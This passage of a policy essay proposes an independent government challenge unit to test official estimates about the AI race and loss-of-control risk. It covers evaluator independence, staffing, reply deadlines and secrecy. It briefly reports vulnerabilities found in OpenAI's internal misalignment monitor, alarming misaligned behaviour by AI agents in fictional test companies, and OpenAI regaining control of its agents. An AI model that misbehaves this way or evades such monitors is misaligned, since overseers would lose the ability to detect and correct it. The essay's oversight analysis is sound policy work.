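In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to consider where AI is heading. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. An earlier Senate bill, published in July 2025, would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). It is unclear whether the committee has met.

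According to Lawfare, the committee's members are senior defence officials who have to forecast AI's development, assess adversaries' progress and devise policies to reduce the risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a legal commentary on the act, add that these policies will cover the evaluation and governance of artificial general intelligence. The committee could therefore ask whether anyone can control such a system, but it is a poor substitute for a challenge unit. If it decided that China was ahead and recommended moving faster, the same officials would have made the estimate, chosen the response and been responsible for carrying it out. The committee would be more useful if it had to reply to a challenge unit's papers.

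The act also creates a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. A challenge unit would instead examine what officials conclude from such assessments.

In October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force on which Kupor serves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

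As director of national intelligence, Clayton is already responsible for alternative analysis, so he could commission a challenge to the six-month estimate. But he may be reluctant to hear that winning is the wrong aim, because he also leads a task force whose goal, in Kupor's words, is "to make sure that we continue to win".

### How to set up the unit

The unit should not depend for its existence on the people it criticises. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of Accenture. Accenture is a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic took a step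 towards independent review in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A government could similarly let a congressional committee approve the head of the challenge unit.

Sincere critics had more effect than assigned ones in Nemeth's experiments. For each paper, a small permanent staff should therefore recruit people who already doubt the estimate. For the six-month estimate, these might include an engineer who thinks the rival is far behind and a researcher who thinks neither side could control the system. The unit should record what each critic believed beforehand so that readers can take it into account.

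The unit also needs technical staff. Generalists suited the CIA Red Cell, but Israel's suspicions about the Syrian reactor came from specialists. For AI, the important questions concern computing power, training methods and safety tests. A clever outsider could ask them but might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The unit's staff should read the underlying evidence, as the Revision Department's officers do. METR would probably not have spotted the miscounted survey answer if it had seen only Anthropic's summary. A unit studying the AI race would need both intelligence about foreign laboratories and internal safety results from American ones. At present, outsiders see those safety results only through agreements that the companies choose to sign.

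The agency should also have to reply to the unit's papers in writing by a deadline, so that they don't go unanswered as Kashi's missile warning did. The reply should state which of the unit's assumptions the agency rejects and what evidence would change its view. A month would be reasonable for most papers, but that is a sixth of the six-month estimate, so urgent cases might need an answer in ten days.

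A public record of when the unit was right and wrong, which the Revision Department lacks, would eventually show whether the unit deserves attention. Suppose official assessments are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the ones the unit objects to are wrong 18 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 130 objections to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, which would take thirteen years at ten papers a year. The unit could shorten this by giving probabilities on questions that will be settled within a few months, such as whether the rival will release a model by March that matches the best American one.

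Other people have proposed parts of this design for AI companies. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. According to The Decoder, Amodei has called for compulsory outside tests, including for loss of control, and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The deadline for replies, the public scorecard and the use of such a unit on intelligence estimates are inferences from older cases, and no government has tried them together on AI.

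### The trouble with the label

Assigning a view to an official devil's advocate suggests that nobody really holds it, and in Nemeth's experiments the role weakened even sincere dissent. This would be a bad way to treat misalignment, because many people in authority are sincerely worried about it, including the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. If the British government assigned the subject to official contrarians, ministers could start to treat serious warnings as a routine exercise.

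No experiment has tested the label on this subject, so the size of the effect is unknown. But a government can largely avoid the effect by asking the unit to challenge estimates rather than to argue that a particular danger is real. Ordinary analysts would assess the risk of losing control of AI and sign their own names to the result. The unit would argue against the six-month estimate this month, and next month it might argue that officials were exaggerating the risk of misalignment. It could point out that some of the most alarming behaviour occurred in fictional companies, and that OpenAI regained control of its agents. People who fear misalignment should welcome this, because an assessment is more persuasive when it has held up against strong objections.

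### Secrecy and size

A secret unit could be useless for years without the public noticing, and an agency could quietly close a good one. The reviews of AI companies suggest some compromises. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers must take METR's word for this, but they at least know how much the redactions matter. A government unit could publish a yearly count of its papers, the replies it received on time and the estimates that changed as a result. It could give the papers themselves to a congressional committee with security clearance.

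Secrecy can also discourage insiders from talking to the unit. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a unit that depends on evidence from insiders needs to give them clear rules about what they may tell it before they speak.

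Small units are also easy to overwhelm. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Six people can't check everything, so nobody should treat their silence about a system as approval. But a challenge unit can choose one claim and test it thoroughly. In October 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found new vulnerabilities.

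Being ignored is a bigger danger for a small unit than missing something. Extra staff would not have helped the Revision Department in September 2023, when nobody had to act on its warning about Hamas or explain why they didn't.

### A unit or a register entry

The two devices supply different parts of bureaucratic standing:

| | Register entry for loss of control | Challenge unit for AI |
|---|---|---|
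| Owner | A department answers for the assessment and the plan | The unit's head answers for the criticism, but nobody becomes responsible for the danger |
| Budget | None attached, though the entry can support a request for money | Salaries for a few staff, and nothing for preparedness |
| Access | Reaches planners across the country, mostly through routine updates | Reaches the president or minister while a decision is open |
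| Reply | The owner must keep the assessment current but need not answer critics | Depends on whether the unit's rules include a deadline |

A register entry suits work that takes years, such as arranging who can order a data centre to shut down. A challenge unit would be better for checking the six-month estimate, because a president might act on it within weeks, long before anyone revised a register. The unit could also challenge the register's score for loss of control, and the department that owns the entry would be the natural one to reply in writing.
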